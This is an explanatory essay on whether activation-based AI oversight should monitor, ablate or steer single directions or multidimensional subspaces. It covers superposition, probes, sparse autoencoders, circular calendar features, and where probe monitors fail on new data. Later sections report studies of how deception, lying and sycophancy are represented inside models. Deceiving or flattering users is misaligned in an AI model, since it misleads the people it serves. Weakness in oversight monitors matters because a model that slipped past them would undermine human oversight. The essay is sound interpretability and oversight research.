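# Single directions or groups and subspaces of features: which should AI oversight target?

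## Directions, subspaces and the three things oversight does with them

Activation-based oversight means supervising a language model using the numbers it computes internally as well as the text it writes. A model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes a vector (a long list of numbers) called an *activation*. The models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) have activations with between 3,584 and 5,120 entries, and each activation can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

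Researchers monitor, ablate and steer activations. In monitoring, they read activations to detect something, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. In ablation, they remove part of an activation so that the model runs without it. In steering, they change an activation during a run to change what the model does. Each task needs a target, which is the part of activation space that represents the concept. The usual target is a single direction, but some concepts seem to take up several dimensions, and a plane or larger subspace might work better for those. Which target is more reliable is mostly an empirical question, but the answer also depends on exactly what one compares.

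### Features as directions

The simplest guess would be that each entry of the activation, each neuron, stands for one thing. In large language models that seems to be rare, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed. They think of a network as representing *features*, properties of the input such as "written in French", and of each feature as having its own direction. An activation $h$ is then a sum,

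$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and the number $f_i$ is its strength on this input. The best-known evidence is older and comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". There is also an argument from how networks work. Most of their arithmetic consists of weighted sums, and a weighted sum can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature has a direction.

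The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that every feature a network uses has a direction, and the weak version holds that some do. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to the strong version, including the circles on which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is hard to refute, and finding a direction for one feature doesn't show that another has one. The survey also includes a case where a search for directions did poorly at first because the feature was described in the wrong terms. Researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The classifiers were 62 to 75% accurate at telling white stones from black, but 99% accurate at telling "my" stones from "yours". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of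 linearity is definite only for a named model, layer, feature definition and dataset, and "the deception direction" is shorthand for a direction specified by all four.

### More features than dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably represents far more properties than that. The proposed explanation is *superposition*, in which the model uses directions that are only almost perpendicular. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Because they are not exactly perpendicular, an active feature makes readings along other directions slightly nonzero, which is called interference. Interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs.

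Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network with five features to store and only two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example that shows when this fails. Three directions lie in a plane at 120° to each other. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the true strengths exactly. If all three features are equally active, the vectors cancel, and no method can distinguish the resulting activation from one with no active features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez,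 Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

Under superposition, the best vector for detecting a feature can differ from the best vector for adding it, even when the feature is one-dimensional. Suppose the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, so that a reading along the cat direction also picks up some of the "happy" feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses this case to distinguish the vector that represents a feature from the vector that extracts it. A probe vector perpendicular to the happy direction recovers "cat" perfectly, although it doesn't point in the cat direction.

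### How researchers find a direction

The quickest way to find a concept's direction from labelled examples is the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on inputs that lack the concept from the average on inputs that have it, then scales the result to length one. Tsatsos built a "safety direction" this way from 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts that share alarming words ("How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?").

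The main alternative is a linear *probe*, usually a logistic regression. Training picks a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for activations $h$ from positive examples and low for those from negative ones. The score depends only on the component of $h$ along $w$, so moving $h$ at right angles to $w$ doesn't change it.

These two methods can return different directions from the same data. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, considers a truth direction that overlaps with the direction of an unrelated feature. Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the classes, so its direction can tilt away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. The difference in means recovers the truth direction, provided the other feature is balanced across the classes. In their experiments, difference-in-means directions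 classified about as accurately as those from logistic regression and had more influence on the model's outputs. As in the cat example, a direction that detects a feature well can work poorly for changing what the model does.

Without labels, researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. In its standard form it minimises, averaged over a great many activations,

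$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \quad \text{with } z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh + b) \text{ and } \hat{h} = Dz + c.$$

The encoder $E$ turns the activation into a list $z$ that is usually several times longer than $h$, and the ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each entry of $z$ by a corresponding direction, a column of $D$, and adds up the results; $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. Penalising the number of nonzero entries would be more direct, but the gradient of that number is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't reduce it. Training typically also keeps the columns of $D$ at length one. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could shrink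 $z$ and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making $z$ sparser.

Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*. Researchers infer its meaning afterwards from the texts on which it is most active. Shi and colleagues treat the columns of $D$ as candidate estimates of the model's features, which seems appropriately cautious. Because each latent has exactly one direction, a feature that fills a plane has to be split across several latents. Group sparsity, which limits how many sets of directions are active at once, is an attempt to remove this restriction.

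### The three tasks in formulas

Let $u$ be a direction, meaning a unit vector. For a $k$-dimensional subspace, let $U$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are mutually perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

| Task | Direction | Subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $s = u^\top h$, one number | $s = U^\top h$, a list of $k$ numbers |
| Ablation | $h' = h - u(u^\top h)$ | $h' = h - U(U^\top h)$ |
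| Steering | $h' = h + \alpha u$ | $h' = h + Uc$ |

In steering, $\alpha$ is a strength that the overseer chooses, and $c$ is a list of $k$ such strengths. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) derives the ablation formula by finding the activation closest to $h$ among all those whose reading along the direction $u$ is zero. That activation differs from $h$ only along $u$, by the amount needed to make the reading zero. The same reasoning gives the subspace formula.

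If an activation is $h = (3, 4, 2)$ and the target is the first axis, the reading is 3, ablation leaves $(0, 4, 2)$, and steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(5, 4, 2)$. If the target is instead the plane of the first two axes, the reading is $(3, 4)$, its norm (its length) is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, and ablation leaves $(0, 0, 2)$. Steering in the plane can also rotate the reading, which steering along a line cannot do. A quarter turn takes the reading from $(3, 4)$ to $(-4, 3)$ and gives a new activation of $(-4, 3, 2)$. If the norm measures how strongly a concept is present and the angle encodes its value, such as the day of the week, this rotation changes the day without changing the strength.

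For this activation, a better-chosen single direction works as well as the plane. Along $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ the reading is 5 and ablation leaves $(0, 0, 2)$, the same results as with the plane. But for the activation $(4, -3, 2)$, the reading along that direction is $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$, while the norm in the plane is still 5. A single direction captures the whole concept only if the in-plane parts of the activations that carry it all lie along one line.

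The formulas also imply that the choice between a direction and a subspace matters more for some tasks than for others. A linear classifier on a subspace reading computes a weighted sum $a^\top(U^\top h)$, which equals $(Ua)^\top h$ and so is, up to scale, a reading along one direction. A subspace can therefore improve a monitor only if the classifier is non-linear (one that uses the norm, for instance) or if the restriction to the subspace leads training to a better direction. Similarly, adding the same $Uc$ to every activation steers along one direction, so the subspace matters for steering only when the change depends on the activation, as in the quarter turn. Ablation has no such equivalence, because removing one direction cannot have the same effect as removing a plane.

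### What a "group" can be

People who recommend groups over single directions can mean at least four things by "group". One possible meaning is a set of separate one-dimensional features on the same theme, such as several kinds of harmful request that each have their own direction and can occur alone.

A subspace may also hold a single feature whose value is several numbers. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature broadly enough to allow this. In its version of superposition, the earlier sum becomes $h = V_1 f_1 + V_2 f_2 + \dots$, where each $f_i$ is a short vector and each $V_i$ is a matrix that places it in activation space. The paper requires each feature to be irreducible, meaning that it can't be broken down into simpler ones.

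A cone is more restrictive than a subspace because it allows only non-negative weights. The cone generated by the first two axes contains $(3, 4, 0)$ but not $(-4, 3, 0)$, so the quarter turn would move the first point out of the cone. The restriction doesn't help with ablation, because bringing the reading along every direction in the cone to zero requires removing the whole subspace that the cone spans. A manifold is a curved shape inside a subspace, like the circle of weekdays. Most points in the plane around such a circle don't correspond to any day.

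It can be hard to tell which of these a model has. Engels and colleagues regard their circles as linear in one sense, since they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear in another, since that subspace has more than one dimension. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) disputes how much can be inferred from the circles, reporting that ordered circles can emerge when a network compresses one-dimensional features whose occurrences correlate. On that account, the circle of months is a set of separate features. Ablating the plane removes the same component either way, but the difference matters to an overseer who wants to remove or steer only one member of the group.

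### What counts as reliable

A monitor scores each input and flags those that score above a threshold. It can miss a real case or raise a false alarm, and moving the threshold trades one error for the other. AUROC summarises this trade-off as the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Probes are attractive as monitors because they need little extra compute, since they reuse activations that the model computes anyway (*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 2026). But the error rate that matters is the one on new data, where probes tend to disappoint. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts failed to carry over to long ones. That work informed the misuse monitors that Google runs on its Gemini models. Tsatsos trained probes on one prompt set and tested them on another, where they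 flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Their lead over a classifier that used only the prompt's text also shrank, from 0.15–0.20 AUROC to 0.03–0.20.

Ablation has to remove the concept completely and damage little else. The formula guarantees a zero reading along $u$, so that reading is no evidence that the removal is complete. The tests of completeness are whether a newly trained probe can still find the concept and whether the behaviour that depended on it has gone. But Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged behaviour does not show that the model made no use of the deleted information, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

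Removing one concept causes collateral damage when its direction overlaps with those of other concepts. *PaCE* (2024) gives the example of "red" and "apple", where deleting "red" by perpendicular projection also disturbs "apple". Suppose "red" is the first axis and "apple" is the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. An activation that contains only "apple", at strength 5, is $(3, 4, 0)$. Ablating "red" leaves $(0, 4, 0)$, and the reading for "apple" falls from 5 to 3.2, although there was no "red" to remove. Ablating a larger subspace generally does more damage, because it removes at least as much of every activation as ablating any single direction inside it. When a subspace removes a concept more thoroughly than a direction does, one should therefore compare it with a random subspace of the same size.

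Steering is reliable if it changes the behaviour in the intended way, on most inputs, by a predictable amount. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists properties a direction would need for this. The feature's strength should rise steadily with $\alpha$, and changing one feature should leave the others unchanged. Barez and colleagues describe steering as brittle in practice, because a direction found on one model, task or kind of text may not work on another. However, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that side effects were regular enough to predict before any intervention, based on scoring steered models' outputs on 67 behaviours, with about 128,000 generations per model.

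## When a concept takes up more than one dimension

It is harder to show that a concept needs a plane in activation space than to find a plane, since any two directions span one. To address this, Engels and colleagues defined when a multidimensional feature can be broken into smaller ones. An overseer may as well work with the smaller features when this is possible, but when it isn't, any single direction misses part of the feature.

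### Reducible and irreducible features

A feature's values over the inputs on which it is active form a cloud of points. Engels and colleagues call the feature *reducible* if rotating and shifting the cloud can split its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that are either separable or a mixture.

Separable means that the two parts are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude are the paper's example. A place name carries both, but knowing one gives little information about the other. In a mixture,

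$$p(a,b) = w\,p(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,q(a,b),$$

which means that $b$ is fixed at zero on a share $w$ of the inputs, and the remaining inputs occupy a different part of the space. Dog breeds are an example if each breed has its own direction, because a poodle then has a reading of zero along the direction for beagles.

A feature can have correlated coordinates and still be reducible. For example, a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud stretched along a diagonal has correlated coordinates, but rotating the axes to line up with the stretch makes them independent.

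Real activations never satisfy these equations exactly, so the paper measures how close they come:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

The separability index $S$ is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, where mutual information is the number of bits that knowing $a$ provides about $b$. Despite the name, a low $S$ means that the feature is more separable. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of the cloud's points that a thin band across it can contain. A high share suggests that many of the points belong to a feature with fewer dimensions. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

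Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week, all equally common. If each day has its own perpendicular direction, the other six days have a value of zero along Monday's direction, so a thin band around zero contains 6/7 of the points and the mixture index is 0.86. If the days instead sit evenly around a circle, no thin band contains more than two of them, and the index is 2/7, or 0.29 (with $\epsilon = 0.1$).

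This definition completes the multidimensional superposition hypothesis of Engels and colleagues, in which an activation is a sum of sparse, irreducible features that far outnumber its dimensions. The features' subspaces are almost perpendicular, meaning that the dot product of unit vectors from two different subspaces never exceeds a small number $\delta$. They prove that the number of such subspaces, like that of single directions, can grow exponentially with the size of the activation. In their construction, however, the exponent shrinks with the square of the subspaces' dimension. The proven upper limit is far higher, but if the construction is close to the best possible, extra dimensions greatly reduce the number of features that fit, and training should favour features with few dimensions.

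### Circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features by clustering the decoder directions of SAEs. Two latents could reconstruct a circle, but both would have to be active on nearly every input that carries the feature. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so training tends to spread many latents around the circle instead. Neighbouring latents point in similar directions, so clustering by cosine similarity (the dot product of unit vectors) should group them. The researchers then reconstructed activations from one cluster's latents at a time and examined the resulting points.

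In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, they sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half by eye. Three clusters showed clear circles, with the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order. The days ranked 9th of the 1,000 by $S \times (1 - M_\epsilon)$, the months 28th and the years 15th. Another way of combining the two indices moved the months down to 105th, so the ranking is only a rough guide. In Mistral 7B, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 clusters and again found days and months, with "winter" between December and January, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible.

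The search was large but found few multidimensional features, and the paper offers several possible explanations. The researchers may have failed to interpret other high-scoring clusters, the clustering may be too weak, most multidimensional features may have more than two dimensions, or such features may be rare. The researchers computed the indices only on planes, so they were no help with features of more than two dimensions.

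To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The prompts covered all 49 combinations of day and duration and all 144 combinations of month and duration.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

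GPT-2 has the circles but does about as well as guessing, so a circle in the activations doesn't prove that the model can use it.

For the two larger models, the researchers reduced the activation on the day or month token to its top five principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. They then trained a linear map from these components to a unit circle. To intervene, they moved the point to the place of another day or month on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. They compared the model's score for the original answer with its score for the answer that the new day or month would imply. They made 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

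In early layers, setting the position on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with the one from a prompt about the other day of the week. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. The researchers also tried a simple form of steering, setting the position to points that no prompt produces, with radii from 0 to 2 and a hundred different angles. Mistral 7B's answer followed the angle.

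The researchers trained a map to look for a circle, which could be the only reason they found one. A further test with the plane from the SAE clusters makes that less likely. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, interventions in that plane shifted the score difference to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the trained map (lower is better). When the researchers applied both to layer 6 without retraining, the SAE plane reached −2.32, while the trained map had almost no effect, at 0.03.

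These are strong results for a narrow task. They show that the position on the circle is enough to set the starting day when everything else in that activation is averaged out. The unmodified model may also rely on other information.

### What one direction reads from a circle

If the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a unit circle, with Monday at angle zero, then each day's reading along Monday's direction is the cosine of its angle, and its reading at right angles to that direction is the sine.

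| Day | Along Monday's direction | At right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Along Monday's direction, Tuesday coincides with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. The direction at right angles separates all seven days but scrambles their order, and its closest two readings differ by only 0.19. In the plane, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart. Reading that single direction would therefore fail at a much lower level of noise than reading both directions together.

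But an overseer rarely needs to know which day it is. It can detect Monday by flagging readings above 0.8 along Monday's direction, and it can detect any other day the same way along that day's direction. Chris Olah makes the general point in *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes from Anthropic. Each point on a circle defines a ray from the origin with a fixed meaning, so a single property chosen in advance still has a direction, even if the feature as a whole is multidimensional.

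A single direction with a threshold can flag only consecutive days, because a straight line cuts a circle into two arcs. It can flag "Saturday or Sunday", since the direction halfway between them gives a reading of 0.90 for both and at most 0.22 for the other days. It can't flag "Monday or Thursday" without also flagging other days. Neighbouring items also become harder to separate as the circle holds more of them. When the direction points at one item, the gap between its reading and its neighbours' is 0.38 for days of the week, 0.13 for months, and 0.00015 for the 365 dates of the year.

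Varying strength causes a different problem. Anthropic's note requires that a feature's strength scale its vector in a linear representation. If it does, a Tuesday at strength 2 has a component of 1.25 along Monday's direction, which sets off the Monday detector. Dividing by the vector's norm in the plane fixes this, and so does comparing the components along all seven days' directions, but both fixes use the whole plane.

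### The subspace and the shape inside it

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) formally describes how a manifold, such as the circle of weekdays, relates to the feature it represents. A feature has a set of possible values with distances between them, such as dates in the yearly cycle. If a continuous one-to-one map takes those values to directions in activation space, the resulting manifold has the same topology as the set of values, so values on a circle give a closed loop and values on a timeline give a curve with two ends.

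The loop need not be flat. When Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral 7B's days and months in three dimensions, both loops curved through the third, which earlier two-dimensional plots had hidden. They suggest that this bending is useful because the next layer mostly takes weighted sums of activations. If a value $z$ is represented along a straight line, a weighted sum can give only a multiple of $z$ plus a constant, but if the curve also bends through dimensions that carry $z^2$ and $z^3$, the sum can include those terms too.

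Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the extra dimensions from the statistics of text. They assume that how often two months occur near each other depends only on the time between them. For word embeddings (one fixed vector per word, learned from which words occur together), they prove that a month at angle $\theta$ then has the coordinates

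$$(a_1\cos\theta,\; a_1\sin\theta,\; a_2\cos 2\theta,\; a_2\sin 2\theta,\; \dots),$$

up to a constant. With the pattern of co-occurrence they found for months, the amplitudes $a_n$ shrink as $n$ grows. The first pair of coordinates is the familiar circle. The second pair goes around twice a year, which puts January in the same place as July.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked the first four of these coordinates on embeddings from 17 million words of Wikipedia. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months.

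There are therefore at least three reasonable ways to count the dimensions that months take up. The manifold is one-dimensional, since a single number (the time of year) specifies a point on it. The visible circle spans two dimensions, and the whole representation spans four or more. Ablating the visible circle's plane would leave the twice-a-year circle intact, which is enough to narrow any month down to two possibilities.

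### One feature or several correlated ones

Olah suspects that any multidimensional feature can also be described as a collection of one-dimensional features that occur together. He proposes testing for continuity. If "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single feature with continuous values. Engels and colleagues ran a version of this test on Mistral 7B and found that "very late on Monday" moved towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" towards Sunday.

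This is suggestive, but separate features could produce the same picture. If "very late on Monday" activated a Monday feature and a Tuesday feature at half strength each, the sum would also lie between the two days. It would fall inside the circle by only 10% of the radius, which would be hard to see in a noisy plot.

Comparing how economical each description is doesn't settle the question either. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) scores a set of features by its size and by the largest number of features needed to describe any one input. A set with one feature for each day of the week scores 7 and 1, while two coordinates in a plane score 2 and 2, so neither description is better on both measures.

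The circles also call for caution because they originate in the statistics of the data. Karkada and colleagues found them in word embeddings, which do no calendar arithmetic. The circle of months remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* similarly traced ordered circles to the compression of correlated features. The shape of a cloud of points is therefore weak evidence of how a model computes, and the interventions on modular arithmetic are better evidence than the circles.

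Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical, and they give an alternative based on interventions in an appendix. Under this alternative, a subspace represents a concept on a set of prompts if swapping the subspace's contents between two prompts always swaps their answers. The concept is multidimensional if no single direction meets this condition. The researchers preferred the statistical definition because it doesn't require choosing the prompts in advance. The alternative seems more useful for oversight, where the behaviour of interest is usually known in advance.

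An easier test is to remove one direction and train a new classifier on what is left. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) did this for the choice between "a" and "an". In all three models, the second classifier did no better than chance and a non-linear one stayed near chance, so the property seems to take up one dimension of the token embeddings. But if a second classifier succeeds, the extra dimensions it uses may belong to other features.

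The same limitation applies to older work on grammar. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) looked for the smallest subspace of the early language models ELMo and BERT from which a classifier could recover a word's part of speech. For 45 categories, 4 to 10 dimensions were enough to come within five percentage points of the best accuracy, while arbitrary labels needed 26 to 256 dimensions. Grammar therefore fits in a small subspace, but the 45 categories could still be many features that never occur together.

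### Beyond calendars and numbers

Position in the night sky is one example of a concept that takes up more than one dimension. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is" for 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They fitted a linear map from the top principal components of the activations to positions on a sphere, testing each object on a map fitted to the others. In all but one model, the map at the best layer explained 65 to 85% of the variance, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. A flat star chart fitted the activations worse.

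Berdnikov and Liokumovich describe this sphere as the first curved irreducible manifold with more than one dimension, because a sphere isn't a product of one-dimensional shapes. Its role is unclear, since they made no interventions and the models have much more precise information about the coordinates than the sphere encodes. It also depends heavily on the prompt, and almost vanished from the top eight components when the models were given general questions about the same objects. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and, in five of the seven models, also found blocks of five and seven dimensions, which are the spherical counterpart of the circle that goes around twice.

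Storan and colleagues also found circles of major and minor chords, both in embeddings computed from Bach's chorales and in a model trained on chord sequences. Modell and colleagues found a loop of colours in text embeddings, and some visual concepts in image models also take up several dimensions. Most of these examples have values at definite distances from one another, like dates, hues or positions in the sky. The theory based on co-occurrence predicts curved shapes for such concepts, but it gives no particular reason to expect one for a property that is simply present or absent.

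*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding a single direction could change a model's output language, but removing that direction did not fully suppress the language, especially in Spanish. The paper contrasts this with refusal, which is often treated as a single direction, and concludes that language identity probably spans several dimensions. Those dimensions could form one irreducible feature or be several redundant ones.

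### Truth, deception and sycophancy

Nobody appears to have directly tested whether deception, sycophancy or any other safety-relevant concept is irreducible. No study seems to have reported either index for such a concept, or shown that one behaves like the circle of weekdays under intervention.

There is good evidence that truth takes up two dimensions. Classifiers trained to separate true from false statements may fail on negated ones such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) addresses this problem and explains that true and false statements separate within a plane. One direction tracks truth in general, and the other tracks truth with its sign reversed for negated statements.

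A simple calculation suggests that this plane is reducible. In an idealised version, true affirmative statements sit at $(1, 1)$ and false ones at $(-1, -1)$, while true negated statements sit at $(1, -1)$ and false ones at $(-1, 1)$. The affirmative statements lie on one diagonal and the negated statements on the other. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives every statement a zero on one of them, which is the defining property of a mixture. In this version, truth consists of two one-dimensional features that never occur together. Real activations are messier, and one of the researchers conceded in an online discussion that even the general truth direction might be a combination of other features.

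Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found that a single truth direction can fail badly on negated statements. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction fitted to affirmative statements separated true from false in new affirmative statements with an AUROC of 0.981. On negated statements, its AUROC was 0.079, meaning it usually ranked false statements above true ones. For well-known facts stated affirmatively, adding a second dimension did not help (0.931 compared with 0.938).

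Such measurements depend on which token one reads the activation from. Vicidomini normally read it at the full stop ending each sentence, where a probe using all dimensions beat the single direction by 0.094 on average. Without the full stop, the last token was the word that made the sentence true or false, and the gap shrank to 0.016. The activation there mostly reflected which word it was, and this made truth look one-dimensional in almost every model.

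*Rift* (2026) reports that a linear probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.000, although the models were small and had been told to lie. This is encouraging for single-direction monitors, but it isn't evidence that deception is one-dimensional, since each weekday is also linearly readable even though the weekdays lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) proposes that deception occupies narrower regions of activation space than honesty, because deceptive answers flip more easily when researchers rephrase the question or add noise. This hypothesis leaves open how many dimensions those regions have.

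Sycophancy looks more like a group of separate features. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and exaggerated praise. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction, but the cosine similarity between them fell from about 0.99 to 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Steering along each direction mostly changed only the matching behaviour.

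*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports instead that several modes of sycophancy share one dominant direction and differ only in components with less variance. The findings may differ partly because the papers make different comparisons. *Gotta Catch them all* subtracts a common baseline from every mode, which would bring out whatever the modes share. Vennemeyer and colleagues contrast each behaviour with examples that lack it, including examples of the other behaviours.

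Applying the two indices to existing datasets would not settle the question. A claim cannot be both true and false, so the two kinds of agreement in the study by Vennemeyer and colleagues never occur together, which pushes the result towards a mixture. The researchers varied praise independently of both, which pushes the result towards separability. A meaningful test would need examples in which these behaviours occur as often, and in the same combinations, as in ordinary use. It would also have to look beyond the directions of greatest variance. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that, in one Gemma model, the direction that best separated sycophantic from other responses carried only 0.1% of the variance, so a search for shapes in the top few principal components would probably have missed it.

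## How single-direction dictionaries break up a concept

SAEs tend to spread a circle, such as the circle of months, over many latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) found 77 latents specific to month names in the Mistral 7B autoencoder that Engels and colleagues searched. Each was active on at least 20% of the occurrences of at least one month and on less than 1% of other tokens.

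Researchers call this *feature splitting*. It is easy to confuse with *feature absorption*, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent accounts for them. Splitting arises when an SAE covers a multidimensional feature with single directions, whereas absorption can happen even if every feature has one direction, as long as one feature implies another.

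In practice, researchers use the terms more loosely. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, also call it splitting when a broad category breaks into narrower ones. In one SAE, for example, they found separate latents for words starting with a capital "L" and a lowercase "l". They consider this mostly harmless, since both latents are easy to find. Splitting is a bigger problem when no latent remains for the broad category. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example in which commas, full stops and question marks each have a latent but punctuation in general has none, even though the general feature may be the one the model uses.

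### Covering a plane with lines

Dalili and Mahdavi ask how many directions a dictionary needs if only $k$ of them may be active for a given feature. Suppose the feature's values lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace, all at the same distance $t$ from the origin. Let $L^{(k)}(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of directions for which every value lies within $\varepsilon$ of the span of some $k$ of them. If $k$ is smaller than $d$, then

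$$L^{(k)}(\varepsilon) \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

for all sufficiently small errors, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. If $k$ is at least $d$, then $d$ directions are enough and the error is zero.

The proof compares areas. Any $k$ directions span a flat piece of the subspace, and the values within $\varepsilon$ of it form a thin band whose area shrinks like $\varepsilon^{d-k}$. A dictionary of $N$ directions gives at most about $N^k$ such bands. These bands must together cover all the feature's values, so $N^k \varepsilon^{d-k}$ must be at least some constant.

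If a dictionary uses $N$ evenly spaced lines to approximate a circle of radius 1, with one line active per input, neighboring lines are $\pi/N$ apart. The worst-placed point is therefore at an angle of $\pi/(2N)$ from its nearest line and a distance of $\sin(\pi/(2N))$ from it. Keeping the worst-case error within 0.1 requires 16 lines, and keeping it within 0.01 requires 158. If two lines can be active at once, two perpendicular lines reconstruct every point exactly.

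These numbers understate how many latents a real SAE needs. The theorem allows negative coefficients, but a ReLU latent can't go below zero, so it covers only half a line. This doubles the counts to 32 and 315. When two latents may be active at once, it takes three directions, 120° apart, to reach every point in the plane.

For features with more dimensions, how fast the bound grows as the error shrinks depends heavily on $k$, the number of latents that may be active at once. For a six-dimensional feature, cutting the error by a factor of ten multiplies the bound by 100,000 if $k = 1$, by 10 if $k = 3$, and by only 1.6 if $k = 5$.

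The theorem assumes local richness, which means that around at least one direction in the subspace, every nearby direction occurs as a value of the feature. A full circle in a plane meets this condition. Seven isolated weekdays don't, and seven latents could reconstruct them perfectly. A curve that bends through four dimensions, as the months seem to do, also fails the condition, because a curve can't fill a patch of a higher-dimensional sphere. The number of lines needed to cover such a curve grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Much faster growth therefore occurs only for features that fill out their subspace, and most of the known examples in language models are closer to curves.

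A bigger limitation is the number of active latents the theorem allows. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the result to activations that contain several features plus noise, but $k$ then counts all the latents active on the input, and it must still be smaller than the feature's dimension. For an SAE with 64 active latents, the theorem therefore covers only features with 65 or more dimensions. It doesn't explain why a two-dimensional circle should split in an SAE that could easily use two or three latents for it.

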